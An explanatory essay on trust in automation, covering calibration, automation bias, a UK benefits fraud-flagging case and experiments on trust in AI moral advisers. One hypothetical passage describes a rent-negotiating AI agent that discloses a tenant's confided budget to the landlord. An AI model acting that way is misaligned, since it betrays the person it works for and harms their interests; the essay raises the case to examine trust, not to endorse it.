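# Trust in Automation and the Ethics of What People and Machines Do Together

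## What trust in automation is, and what makes a joint result ethically acceptable

Trust in automation is a person's attitude that a machine will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose something. Engineers and psychologists first studied it among operators of industrial plants, and the research now also covers pilots using autopilots, doctors using diagnostic software, and office workers using AI assistants. Most researchers study how to keep people from trusting machines too much or too little, so that person and machine perform well together. The ethical question is wider because what they do together often affects people who had no say in it.

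For example, an official in a benefits office might receive a new claimant's request for an advance, a payment that covers bills until the first full benefit arrives. A program has flagged the request as a fraud risk, and the official can pay, refuse or ask for more evidence. Five parties are involved. The official is the user and the program is the machine. The designers chose the data from which the program learned and the score at which it raises a flag. The employer, here a government department, decided to adopt the program, set the official's workload and wrote the rules on overruling a flag. The claimant is the person affected, and never chose to depend on the machine. The official and the program take part in a joint activity, meaning that their contributions depend on each other and produce one result, a payment or a refusal.

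Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs a system of this kind. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a public record from December 2025, describes a program that estimates the probability of fraud in each request for an advance on Universal Credit, a state benefit. DWP used to require every claimant to attend a face-to-face appointment before it paid an advance. Staff now concentrate on the requests that the program rates as high-risk. Unlike in the imagined arrangement, the official does not learn that the program made the referral and sees no risk rating, and DWP mixes in requests from a randomised control group. The official therefore can neither trust nor distrust the program, and the department relies on it on the official's behalf.

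### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Automation means having a machine or program do all or part of a task that a person would otherwise do. It includes autopilots, alarms and plant controllers, as well as AI systems that advise people or act for them.

The usual definition of trust in such machines comes from Lee and See's *Trust in Automation* (2004), a review that draws on research into trust between people. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help achieve the trusting person's goals under uncertainty and vulnerability. *Multidisciplinary perspectives on human‑AI team trust* (Tielman, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) points out that uncertainty is necessary because somebody with perfect knowledge of another agent could act on that knowledge without needing to trust. Vulnerability is less simple in the benefits office, because the official risks only a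 little, perhaps a reprimand or a missed target, while the claimant may lose the rent money. Since the definition refers only to the trusting person's goals, it covers the claimant's loss only as far as the official cares about it.

Reliance is the behaviour of following the machine's advice or leaving the task to it. Lee and See distinguish it from trust using a scheme from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour when circumstances allow. Not everyone separates the two this way. Sheridan (2019), in *Individual Differences in Attributes of Trust in Automation*, finds no agreed definition in the field and describes trust as a propensity to accept vulnerability and use the automation anyway, which researchers can measure by what people say or by what they do. But use is an imperfect measure of trust because it also depends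 on other things. Lee and See mention operators who trust a machine and mean to use it but have no time to engage it, or for whom engaging it takes more effort than it saves.

People may also rely on a program they don't trust. Suppose the official thinks the fraud program is poor, but has forty requests to clear by five o'clock and must write a page of justification for each flag they overrule. The official will probably follow most of the flags, and an observer who counted agreements would record high trust where there was hardly any. A colleague may think the program is excellent but not use it, because a court has ordered the department to switch it off.

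Trustworthiness consists of the properties that make a machine, and the people behind it, deserve trust. Sheridan's list for the machine includes statistical reliability, usefulness, robustness to variations in the task, understandability, and some indication of what it will do next. Sheridan also notes that some writers use the word for the user's judgement, which can cause confusion. The European guidelines for trustworthy AI, as Tielman and colleagues describe them, go well beyond reliability to include human oversight, privacy, fairness and accountability, several of which protect people other than the user.

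DWP reports that its model is about three times as effective as random selection at identifying fraud risk, but most of its flags could still be wrong. DWP's upper estimate of fraud and error in advances for 2024–25 is £60 million out of £800 million, or 7.5 per cent. If about 7.5 per cent of requests were fraudulent, three times that rate would be 22.5 per cent, and more than three-quarters of the flagged requests would be honest. This calculation is only a rough guide, because the estimate counts money that got past the controls. An official who reasoned this way, and treated a flag only as a reason to look closely, would have calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches the machine's trustworthiness for the task and case at hand. Treating the flag as proof would be over-trust, and ignoring it would be under-trust.

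The amount of trust a machine deserves can also change after people have decided how much to trust it. *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error*, from the British privacy campaign group Big Brother Watch, concerns a separate tool for housing benefit. In the pilot, two in three of the high-risk cases that staff reviewed involved a wrong payment, but after three years of real use only one in three did. An official whose trust was still based on the pilot would by then have trusted the tool too much.

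### From pasteurisation plants to appropriate reliance

Much of the early evidence on trust and reliance comes from a simulated pasteurisation plant. Participants acted as operators, running parts of the plant by hand or leaving them to automatic controllers, and rated how much they trusted the controllers. Lee's (1992) doctoral thesis, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, supervised by the psychologist Neville Moray, reports four such experiments. Faults in the plant affected trust over several trials, not just when they occurred. A statistical model that combined trust, confidence in one's own manual control and each operator's standing bias accounted for between 60.9 and 86.5 per cent of the variation in use of the three controllers. Trust therefore mattered a great deal, but an operator who trusted a controller might still leave it off because they were confident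 in their own manual control.

Muir and Moray (1996) also found a strong correlation between trust and use. Operators used automation they trusted and did the job manually when they distrusted it. They also monitored trusted automation less, which saves effort while the machine works but makes its failures more likely to go unnoticed. Muir and Moray reported that trust began with faith and moved on to dependability and then predictability, the reverse of the order psychologists had described in close relationships. But when Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021) repeated the procedure with undergraduates in *Revisiting human-machine trust*, they found that faith was not the best predictor of overall trust.

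Parasuraman and Riley (1997) gave the field its terms for misplaced reliance on automation. Misuse is relying on automation too much, which can lead to poor monitoring and biased decisions. Disuse is failing to use automation that would help. It is commonly caused by false alarms, which often arise because designers set the alarm's threshold without considering how rare the condition is. Fraud in benefit advances may well be rare enough for this to happen. An official who has checked twenty flagged files and found no fraud may stop taking flags seriously and miss a fraudulent claim in the next one.

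Parasuraman and Riley use the term "abuse" for cases where designers and managers automate a function without due regard for its effect on human performance, leaving the operator with whatever the machine doesn't do. Part of the fault then lies with those designers and managers rather than the user. Something similar happened at Britain's tax office, HMRC, which wrongly stopped child benefit for 23,000 families after data falsely showed that they had emigrated. Morning Star's *HMRC scheme that wrongly cut child benefits did not ‘adequately consider’ impact* (2026) reports that the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, found that HMRC lacked experienced staff and had removed a check against payroll tax records. The watchdog still thought HMRC was right to look for innovative solutions, according to Civil Service World's *HMRC ‘must learn lessons’ from botched crackdown on Child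 Benefit fraud* (2026). Better judgement among caseworkers might have caught some of the errors, but HMRC had removed one of the means of catching them.

Lee and See organized this work around appropriate reliance, meaning reliance that fits what the automation can do. They give examples of people relying on automation too much and too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course and ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

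Lee and See adopted Lee and Moray's division of the information behind trust into performance, process and purpose, to explain how trust might come to fit the machine. Performance is what the automation does, including its record of reliability. Process is how it works and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers made it and whether people are using it as intended. The benefits official might know how often flags prove right, roughly which features of a request raise the score, and that the designers meant the program to select requests for review, not to decide them. Trust tends to be stable when it rests on several of these grounds, but can collapse after a few failures if it rests on only one. In a person, purpose corresponds to benevolence, and whether a machine can deserve that moral kind of trust is a separate dispute.

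Trust does not depend on information alone. Lee and See regard it as ultimately an affective response, closer to a feeling than to a calculation. Reputation, gossip and workplace culture can form it before a user has any experience of the machine.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence, even when the evidence is right. It leads to errors of commission, such as refusing an advance because it was flagged when the papers in the file are in order, and errors of omission, such as passing a forged request because it was not flagged. Psychologists trace the bias to people's preference for the easiest way to decide, their belief that machines analyse better than people, and their tendency to make less effort when they share a task. Stated intentions offer little protection. In one experiment, every pilot who received a false automated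 instruction to shut off an engine did so, although the same pilots said in interviews that they would only have reduced the power to idle. Adding a second person does not reliably help either, since teams have done no better than individuals at noticing what an automated device missed. In one study, holding people accountable for the accuracy of their decisions reduced the bias.

DWP says it mixes control cases into the referrals because of human bias. An official who cannot see a risk rating cannot defer to it, so this should reduce errors of commission, but it does little about errors of omission. According to the same public record, some requests go through automatically. The human decision that DWP calls its ultimate safeguard therefore protects the people whose requests reach an official, but it catches no fraud in the rest.

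### What counts as ethically acceptable

Researchers have studied how well people and machines perform together far more than whether the results are acceptable. Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, reviewed 104 empirical studies of human-AI teams from 2015 to 2025. The studies examined performance most often, followed by trust, and few examined ethics.

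A joint result is ethically acceptable if its harms are justified and fairly spread, if it respects the rights of those affected, and if someone can answer for it. These tests do not presuppose an ethical theory. A utilitarian, who judges actions by the welfare they produce, may value rights because respecting them makes people better off. A Kantian, who starts from the respect owed to persons, has different reasons to care about harm. Both can apply the tests, though they may disagree about which takes priority when two conflict.

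DWP's own fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), shows what applying them involves. On harm, the department can cite savings and a median delay of only one day for flagged requests that officials go on to approve. Claimants whom officials wrongly refuse are worse off. The spread of the harm is more problematic. The program referred non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals, yet officials were no more likely to reject their requests after a referral, so a larger share of honest foreign claimants went through the extra scrutiny. The program also referred some age groups more often, and a smaller proportion of those referrals proved correct. DWP concluded that there was minimal concern of discrimination, kept the model in use and committed to retraining it. But DWP counts a referral as correct when the official refuses payment, so even a mistaken refusal counts as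 a success for the program.

The rights at stake include protection from discrimination. Too few of the claimants whom the program flagged had answered DWP's equality questions, so the department could test only age, one of the nine characteristics that the Equality Act 2010 protects. It remains unknown whether the program disadvantages one sex or ethnic group more than others. DWP treated nationality as unprotected, although the Act's definition of race includes it.

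Claimants can appeal against any payment decision, which makes the department somewhat answerable to them. But an official who does not know that a program picked out a request cannot tell the claimant why the department looked at it twice. Hiding the program's role from the official protects the claimant against automation bias but also makes the decision harder to explain, and improving the official's trust would not remove that conflict.

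Parliament has also had difficulty getting an account. In October 2026 an MP asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation each year since 2023, how many of those referrals officials had upheld, and how the rates differed between protected groups. The answer, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), gave no figures on referrals and said that DWP does not use AI or machine learning to refer claims directly for fraud investigation. That wording presumably does not cover the Advances model, which sends requests to staff for a decision on payment. A month later IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the department was testing a model to pick Universal Credit claims for review, again with the assurance that staff will make all decisions. Claimants therefore know that staff make the decisions, but not yet who would be accountable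 for a badly chosen threshold.

### Non-cognitive factors

A user's estimate of how well the machine performs is only one influence on the joint result. The others considered here are social cues, security, responsibility and autonomy, together called "non-cognitive factors". Officials may agree with a program more often than its accuracy warrants if it words its flags courteously. A fraudster who learns which answers avoid a flag can exploit the department's reliance on the program. Officials who expect to be blamed for missing fraud, but not for turning away honest claimants, will lean towards refusal whatever they think of the program. It also matters whether the program may refuse payment by itself, and whether officials still decide for reasons they have examined and accept.

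The label "non-cognitive" is loose. An official's expectation that the manager will take the blame is a belief, and so, on most accounts, is a judgement about who deserves it. Both are as cognitive as an estimate of accuracy, though neither is an estimate of the machine's performance. The label is also unrelated to non-cognitivism, a view in metaethics, the branch of philosophy that asks what moral judgements are. Non-cognitivists hold that moral judgements express attitudes such as approval or disapproval rather than beliefs. People who accept that view and people who reject it can agree that fear of blame changes what an official does with a flag.

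## Relying on a machine's ability and trusting its morality

Lee and See's definition of trust covers both a colleague and a pump controller, but many philosophers think it leaves out what is special about trusting a person. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the moral philosopher Annette Baier argued that something we merely rely on disappoints us when it fails, while someone we trust can betray us. Her example was Immanuel Kant, whose habits were so regular that his neighbours used him as a clock. If Kant had overslept, his neighbours might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them, because he did not keep his hours for their benefit.

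The same difference can arise in the benefits office. The official has reason to complain to the supplier or stop using the fraud program if it misses a forged payslip, but has reason to feel betrayed if a colleague accepts the payslip as a favour to a friend.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers regard trust as reliance "plus some extra factor", in Katherine Hawley's phrase. Trusting someone means relying on them to be competent and willing, and it exposes us to betrayal. The extra factor concerns why we expect the other person to be willing, and philosophers disagree about what it is.

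*Capable but Amoral* (Tolmeijer, Christen and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar distinction in experimental economics. There, trust means accepting the risk that somebody will exploit you for their own gain, while reliance means accepting the risk that they will make an honest mistake. This distinction matters because people can care which risk they face even when the chance of loss and the expected outcome are the same.

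### The argument that people cannot trust machines

An expert group advising the European Commission proposed that people should build a relationship of trust with AI. Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, objects that this treats AI too much like a person. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Trusting someone goes beyond predicting what they will do. It includes expecting them to act out of goodwill, or because they recognise that you are counting on them.
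2. Only something with feelings and motives can have goodwill, and only something that can answer for its actions can recognise an obligation to the person counting on it.
3. Machines have no feelings or motives of this kind and cannot answer for what they do.
4. People can therefore rely on machines but cannot trust them. Anyone who claims to trust a machine is either mistaken or speaking loosely about the people who made it.

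Ryan accepts that AI meets the requirements of a "rational" account of trust, which is based on evidence and prediction, but argues that this account describes reliance, not trust. Ryan also thinks that calling AI trustworthy does harm because it makes trust between people less meaningful and distracts from the responsibility of those who develop and use the systems. That worry could be justified even if Ryan is wrong about what counts as trust, because calling AI trustworthy could make sense and still mislead people.

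*Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) quotes two blunter statements of this point. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger called trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense", and Batya Friedman and colleagues wrote that "people trust people, not technology".

### Replies to the argument

One could resist the argument by denying that trust needs goodwill. Even between people, that requirement seems doubtful, since a patient can trust a surgeon who plainly dislikes them but takes the job seriously. The sociologist Diego Gambetta treated trust as an estimate of probability, so that A trusts B when A thinks B is likely enough to do what A needs. *Trust & Trust-Engineering in Artificial Intelligence Research* classes such theories as accounts of mere reliance and presents them alongside the engineer's definition of reliability, which is the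 probability that an item can perform a required function under given conditions for a stated time. Machines can deserve trust in this sense. But a probability does not explain why a friend's lie is worse than a wrong weather forecast, which is what Baier wanted to explain.

Hawley's own account is better. On this account, to trust someone to do something is to believe that they have a commitment to do it and to rely on them to keep it. It doesn't require goodwill, and it easily explains betrayal as a broken commitment. A machine does not seem able to commit itself to anything, but the company that sells it and the hospital or government department that uses it can.

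One reply is that people who trust a machine really trust the people behind it. Ryan could accept this, because it concedes that we do not trust the machine itself. Some researchers already measure this kind of trust. Everett and colleagues list one questionnaire that asks users whether the developers are trustworthy, and another that asks whether they feel assured because a reputable institution made the system. But hundreds of people may have worked on a system, and its users may know none of them. An honest company can also release a system that behaves in ways the company did not foresee.

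A more ambitious reply is that some machines now give reasons and act on them. If a user tells a chatbot that they will present its translation in court, it may flag a doubtful phrase it would otherwise have ignored. The chatbot then seems to be responding to the user's reliance on it. A sceptic can answer that the user's message changes the output much as turning a dial changes a thermostat, and that the chatbot has nothing at stake if the translation is wrong. The chatbot may also give reasons that had little to do with how it produced the answer. Defenders can reply that we judge people's responsiveness by their conduct too, and that people are often wrong about their own reasons.

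### A satnav, a surgical robot and a conversational agent

How well these replies work depends on the machine. If a satnav sends a driver to a closed bridge, the driver has reason to be annoyed with it but no reason to feel betrayed. The satnav gives the same directions whether the driver is late for a funeral or out for a Sunday drive, so it does not respond to the driver's dependence on it. In Gambetta's sense, the driver trusted the satnav, but this means only that the driver thought it would probably be right. But if the company that made it had secretly taken money to send drivers past certain petrol stations, drivers could fairly say that the company had betrayed them.

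*Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence* raises the question of whether people are justified in trusting opaque machines used in medicine. Suppose a surgical robot stitches an artery without a surgeon guiding each movement. The unconscious patient is far more vulnerable than the driver, but vulnerability alone does not turn reliance into trust. If the robot tears the artery because a joint has worn out, it has not betrayed the patient, whereas a hospital that skipped maintenance to save money has, because it was committed to looking after them. The robot might stop and display the reason when its sensors detect bleeding, but it would do the same for a dummy that leaked red dye. The patient may never have chosen the robot. They trusted the surgeon to judge when to rely on it, and Hawley's account describes that trust well.

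A conversational AI agent is a harder case. Suppose a tenant asks an agent to negotiate the rent and confides the most they can afford. The agent replies that it understands, then gives the landlord the figure. If the company that trained the agent made it favour landlords, the company betrayed the tenant. If nobody intended or expected the disclosure, the tenant may feel betrayed without being able to say by whom. On Gambetta's account, we can say that the tenant overestimated the chance of discretion, but the account does not distinguish an agent that reveals a number by accident from one that reveals secrets whenever this helps to close a deal.

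Ryan's argument is convincing for the satnav and the surgical robot. For the agent, it depends on whether responding to someone's dependence requires feelings and motives or only the right pattern of behaviour. Philosophers have not settled this, but the tenant can be careful without an answer. They need to know how often the agent makes mistakes, and also whose side it takes when their interests conflict with someone else's, which an accuracy figure doesn't measure.

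### Measuring capacity trust and moral trust

Even if Ryan is right about the concept, people may still treat machines as things they can trust. A 2026 preprint that Everett and colleagues cite found that people think it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". Psychologists can therefore study moral trust in machines without assuming that any machine has morals.

Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman designed a questionnaire, the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust, to measure trust in a machine's ability separately from trust in its morality. As Starr, Malle and Williams (2021) explain in *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors*, it has 16 items in four groups of four. Items about being reliable and capable, such as "skilled", give a score for capacity trust. Items about being ethical and sincere, such as "has integrity", give a score for moral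 trust, which is trust that an agent is honest, well-meaning and guided by the right reasons. People can also mark an item as not fitting the machine. An older, widely used scale combines "the system is reliable" and "the system has integrity" in a single score, so a high score could come from either.

Whether a machine's ability or its morality matters more to trust seems to vary with the machine. Everett and colleagues describe a preprint covering 20 AI systems, in which performance was the better indicator of overall trust for some, such as Google Maps, and morality for others, such as autonomous killer drones.

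Starr and colleagues used the questionnaire in an online experiment about a runaway train in a coal mine. A repairman could let the train kill four miners or divert it so that it killed one, and asked an assistant for an opinion. Some participants read that the assistant was human and others that it was a robot. They gave the human more moral trust (4.55 against 3.66 on a scale from 0 to 7). Capacity trust did not differ overall, but the robot scored higher when the assistant recommended diverting the train.

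Of the 370 participants who read about the robot, 38.9 per cent objected that one cannot meaningfully blame a robot, and the researchers excluded them from the analysis behind these scores. Their objection is close to Ryan's premise that machines cannot answer for what they do.

### Following an adviser that seems capable but amoral

Tolmeijer and colleagues tested whether people who doubt a machine's morality also refuse to follow the machine. They recruited 428 people online (average age 26) to play drone operators in a simulation built with a video-game engine. Some had to deliver gas masks after an explosion at a chemical factory. Others had to shoot down a terrorist's drone before it reached a football stadium, knowing that the wreckage might kill people on the ground.

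For each decision, the operator had 30 seconds to choose one of three locations. In one rescue, for example, the options were an 83 per cent chance of saving 34 people, a 51 per cent chance of saving 87, or a 48 per cent chance of saving 92. The first option is the most likely to succeed, but it saves only about 28 people on average, while each of the others saves about 44. No option is clearly right, because people may reasonably disagree about how much risk to accept to save more people.

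Every participant made four decisions with a human expert and four with an AI expert, in random order. For about half of the participants, the experts were advisers, who made a recommendation and left the choice to the operator. For the rest, they were deciders, who chose a location that the operator could veto. The researchers kept the quality of advice the same for the human and the AI, and neither gave clearly bad advice.

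Participants gave the AI more capacity trust (5.66 against 5.15) and the human more moral trust (5.00 against 4.46). Overall trust was slightly higher for the AI. On average, about 121 participants marked each moral item as not applicable to the AI, compared with about 45 for the human. Whether the expert was an adviser or a decider made no significant difference to trust.

The study's abstract reports that participants accepted the AI's recommendations and decisions more often than the human's. The detailed results show a smaller difference:

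| Decision | Followed the human expert | Followed the AI expert |
|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 48% |
| Second | 51% | 45% |
| Third | 54% | 61% |
| Fourth | 57% | 62% |

Only the differences in the third and fourth decisions were statistically significant. Averaged over all four, participants followed the AI 54 per cent of the time and the human 53 per cent. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that people prefer an AI's advice on ethical decisions, but better evidence that lower moral trust in the AI did not stop them from following it. The setting may have helped the AI, since people with half a minute to compare probabilities have good reason to value a machine's ability.

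Participants also rated, from 1 to 7, how morally responsible each party was for the collateral damage. They gave the human expert 4.39 and the AI only 2.64, while the AI's programmer received 3.69 and its seller 3.81. Participants held themselves as responsible when they worked with the AI as when they worked with the human expert, perhaps because the training in every version had told them that they were ultimately responsible. Many users thus seem to share the philosophers' view that the people behind a machine bear some responsibility for what it does.

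### Aversion to artificial moral advisers

An artificial moral adviser is an AI system designed to help people make ethical decisions. *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025) reports four preregistered studies of such advisers with 2,604 participants in Britain. Two of the studies, with 2,038 participants in total, directly compared advisers described as human with advisers described as AI.

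In one study, participants read dilemmas such as whether to smother a crying baby so that enemy soldiers do not find the people hiding with it. They gave their own opinion, saw a recommendation from a human or AI adviser, and then rated the adviser. The recommendation was either utilitarian, appealing to the greater good, or non-utilitarian, appealing to a duty not to kill. Participants trusted the AI less than the human even when both gave the same advice for the same stated reason. They were also less willing to trust the AI on other issues, and would have blamed someone more for following its advice. Participants trusted advisers more when they agreed with them, but the aversion to AI remained after accounting for agreement.

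The other comparison added milder dilemmas, such as whether to spend a week building houses for charity or keep a lonely mother company after an operation, and the aversion appeared again. Participants expected the AI to be more utilitarian than the human, and were more surprised when the AI gave non-utilitarian advice than when the human did. Perhaps for this reason, recommending that one person be sacrificed reduced trust in the human more than in the AI.

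The remaining two studies did not label the advisers but varied how consistent they were. In the larger study, 48.5 per cent of participants thought the adviser who always gave utilitarian advice was the most likely to be an AI. Participants most trusted the adviser who never gave utilitarian advice. Part of the aversion may therefore come from people expecting a machine to have a particular kind of morality, rather than believing it has none.

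### Why people follow advisers they say they distrust

Myers and Everett measured what people said about advisers, not whether the advice changed anyone's mind. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) examined both. Participants rated human advisers as more trustworthy, but language models were just as persuasive in everyday moral dilemmas. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026), a study of 6,896 people in 12 countries, also found that people generally trusted human advisers more, yet tended to move their judgements towards the AI's advice, especially when it appealed to duties rather than the greater good.

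People who give an adviser a low trust rating but follow its advice aren't necessarily contradicting themselves. The rating is about the adviser in general, and they may still find a particular recommendation sensible. Myers and Everett found some support for this. Participants who agreed with an AI's advice still expected to agree with it less often in future than with a human who had given the same advice. They apparently thought the AI's good advice was partly luck.

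The two kinds of trust may also have opposing effects. In the drone simulation, confidence in the AI's ability could make up for doubts about its integrity. A dilemma about smothering a baby involves much less calculation, so a single question about trustworthiness probably mostly measures moral trust. People can also trust a machine less than a person and still trust it enough to follow it. In Tolmeijer and colleagues' study, the AI scored lower than the human on moral trust but still above the middle of the scale.

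These explanations are plausible, but none of the experiments tests them against one another. It is clearer that low moral trust in a machine does little to protect the people its advice affects.

### Sharing reasons and handing over decisions

People are more hesitant when a machine would act in their place. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, gave 121 people in the United States and Britain a questionnaire about their values and used the answers to build three AI advisers for each person. The first recommended the decision that the person's values favoured and gave reasons based on those values. The second recommended the same decision for reasons the person cared less about. The third appealed to the person's values but recommended the opposite decision.

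In one dilemma, the user had to choose between going to a friend's birthday party and preparing a work presentation. If the user valued caring for others above achievement, the adviser that matched both the user's decision and reasons recommended the party because being there shows that you care. The adviser that matched only the decision recommended the party because it would strengthen the user's reputation. The adviser that matched only the reasons recommended staying at home because caring for a friend also means not overextending yourself.

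Across eight such dilemmas, participants chose the adviser that shared only their reasons 40 per cent of the time, the one that shared both their reasons and their decision 31 per cent, and the one that shared only their decision 29 per cent. This suggests that people who ask for advice may want to hear a different conclusion, so long as it starts from something they care about. However, the researchers inferred each person's preferred decision from the values questionnaire instead of asking what the person would do, so some participants who seemed to choose a dissenting adviser may have agreed with it.

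Participants then considered the same advisers for new tasks, without seeing what the advisers would say, and this time they could refuse them all. They refused all the advisers in 12 per cent of cases when the adviser would only be consulted, 27 per cent when it would draft a message for them to review, and 38 per cent when it would act on their behalf. They no longer preferred the adviser that shared only their reasons. No adviser was a clear favourite for any role, so participants did not reliably let an adviser act for them even when it shared both their reasons and their decision.

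The comparison between consulting and acting is the most informative because both used the same six tasks, while the drafting tasks were different. All the choices were hypothetical. In Tolmeijer and colleagues' simulation, by contrast, giving the expert more power had no significant effect on trust or reliance, but the operator kept a veto and could not refuse the expert altogether.

Three of Park and colleagues' six tasks were personal, such as replying to an apology, and three affected outsiders, such as people applying for a job or posting in an online forum. Participants refused to let any adviser act in 37 per cent of the personal cases and 40 per cent of the others. Whether somebody else would bear the consequences seems to have made little difference to their willingness to hand over a decision.

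## Calibrated trust, how it is defined, measured and lost

Whether people trust a machine too much depends on how good the machine is. Comparing their trust in it with their trust in a person shows only which of the two they trust more. Lee and See define calibration as the correspondence between a person's trust in automation and the automation's capabilities. On a graph with capability along the bottom and trust up the side, perfectly calibrated trust lies on the diagonal. Over-trust lies above it, and under-trust, which Lee and See call distrust, lies below it.

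Capability is only part of what makes a machine trustworthy, but most research on calibration covers capability alone, because accuracy is much easier to measure than integrity.

### Resolution and specificity

A person's trust can be right on average even when it is wrong at every moment. Suppose 25 per cent of the fraud program's flags are correct, and an update raises the figure to 75 per cent. An official guesses 45 per cent before the update and 55 per cent after it. The average guess is right, but the official trusted the program too much before the update and too little afterwards. Lee and See call this low resolution, meaning that large changes in capability produce only small changes in trust. A colleague whose guess rises from 45 to 95 per cent has high resolution but poor calibration, because the guess rises as much as the program's accuracy does but is always 20 points too high.

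Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular part of the machine or a particular moment. If the program is good at spotting forged payslips and poor at spotting false addresses, an official with high functional specificity will trust its payslip flags more than its address flags. An official who trusts the whole program equally will probably trust it too much on addresses and too little on payslips. Temporal specificity means that trust follows short-term changes in the machine's performance as well as its long-run record. When the feed of tax records breaks down one morning, the official should trust that morning's flags less, even if the program has been reliable for years.

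These terms are more than twenty years old, but researchers still use them. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) applies all three to AI coding assistants, and treats specificity as a reminder that trust depends on context. Specificity is probably harder to achieve with these assistants than with a pump controller, because the same assistant does thousands of different tasks and sounds much the same in all of them.

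### Trust that is right by luck

Researchers disagree about what makes trust appropriate. Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, examined 65 studies published between 2012 and mid-2022. Sixteen used the term "calibrated trust", eight "appropriate reliance" and six "warranted trust", and studies that used the same term often defined it differently. Mehrotra and colleagues call trust appropriate when a person's belief about an AI's trustworthiness matches its actual trustworthiness. They reserve "calibrated" for trust that has become appropriate through correction over time.

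Trust is warranted when the machine's trustworthiness causes it. In principle, one can test for this by making the machine better or worse and seeing whether trust changes. Mehrotra and colleagues give the example of an online shop whose polished design leads a customer to trust it. If the shop happens to be honest, the trust is appropriate but not warranted, because the customer would have trusted a dishonest shop with the same design. Similarly, an official who trusts the fraud program because of its smart interface may trust it by exactly the right amount today, but won't notice if it gets worse.

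Some of the reviewed definitions concern behaviour rather than belief. One study defined appropriate trust as the share of tasks in which participants used the model's correct predictions and ignored its wrong ones, which amounts to the accuracy of their final decisions. This share is easy to measure, but the definition equates reliance with trust.

### Measuring over-reliance and under-reliance

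The usual behavioural measures are over-reliance, the share of the machine's wrong advice that a user follows, and under-reliance, the share of its right advice that the user rejects. Researchers need both figures, because a user can score zero on one of them by following all the advice or rejecting all of it. They also need to know what the user would have decided alone. Otherwise they may mistake a user who independently made the same error as the machine for one who relied on it. Many experiments therefore have users decide once before seeing the advice and again afterwards.

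Matching the overall amount of reliance to a machine's accuracy is not enough, as a small example shows. Suppose a machine chooses between two options, such as genuine and fraudulent, and is right 70 per cent of the time. A user who always follows it is also right 70 per cent of the time. Another user tries to match the machine's accuracy by following it in 70 per cent of cases, chosen at random. This user is right when following right advice (0.7 × 0.7 = 49 per cent of cases) and when rejecting wrong advice (0.3 × 0.3 = 9 per cent), for a total of only 58 per cent.

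The second user estimates the machine's accuracy correctly, but mistakenly turns a 70 per cent chance of being right into a 70 per cent rate of following. If the user has no other information, following the machine every time is the best choice. Following it less often helps only if the user can tell, at least to some extent, which advice is wrong. The third user below also follows 70 per cent of the advice, but is better at choosing which advice to follow.

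| User | Advice followed | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows | 100% | 100% | 0% | 70% |
| Follows at random | 70% | 70% | 30% | 58% |
| Partly tells good advice from bad | 70% | 35% | 15% | 79% |
| Always tells good advice from bad | 70% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

If the machine is right with probability p, and the user follows a share a of its right advice and a share b of its wrong advice, the user's accuracy is pa + (1 − p)(1 − b). This is better than always following the machine only if the user catches more errors than they create, which means (1 − p)(1 − b) must be greater than p(1 − a). The user must therefore be more than 2.3 times as likely to reject wrong advice as right advice if the machine is right 70 per cent of the time, and more than 19 times as likely if it is right 95 per cent of the time. As machines get better, human checking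 becomes less likely to improve average accuracy, though the remaining errors may matter just as much to the people they affect.

The user's own ability matters too. Someone who is right 80 per cent of the time alone, and cannot tell when the machine does better, should ignore a machine that is right 70 per cent of the time. The operators in Lee's pasteurisation plant also took into account their confidence in their own skill.

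Real users can tell good advice from bad, but not very well. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) analysed the decisions of 283 people who predicted whether university students in Portugal would graduate or drop out. Participants saw each student's grades, family background and tuition debts, made a prediction, saw the AI's suggestion and then made a final prediction. The researchers set the AI to be right in about 73 per cent of cases. Participants did not learn during the task whether their decisions were correct.

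When the AI disagreed with them, participants switched to its answer in 48 per cent of the cases where it was right and 34 per cent of the cases where it was wrong, so their under-reliance was 52 per cent and their over-reliance 34 per cent. The AI's advice raised their accuracy from 65.5 to 72.3 per cent, but they would have done about as well by accepting every suggestion without looking at the student's record.

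### How people learn which machines to trust

People usually revise their trust as they watch a machine succeed and fail. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) summarises earlier experiments in which failures lowered trust much more than successes raised it. This can be rational. Suppose a user thinks a new machine is equally likely to be good, and right 90 per cent of the time, or poor, and right 60 per cent of the time. The user should expect it to be right 75 per cent of the time. One success should raise this figure to 78 per cent, while one failure should lower it to 66 per cent. The failure has a larger effect because a poor machine fails four times as often as a good one but succeeds two-thirds as often.

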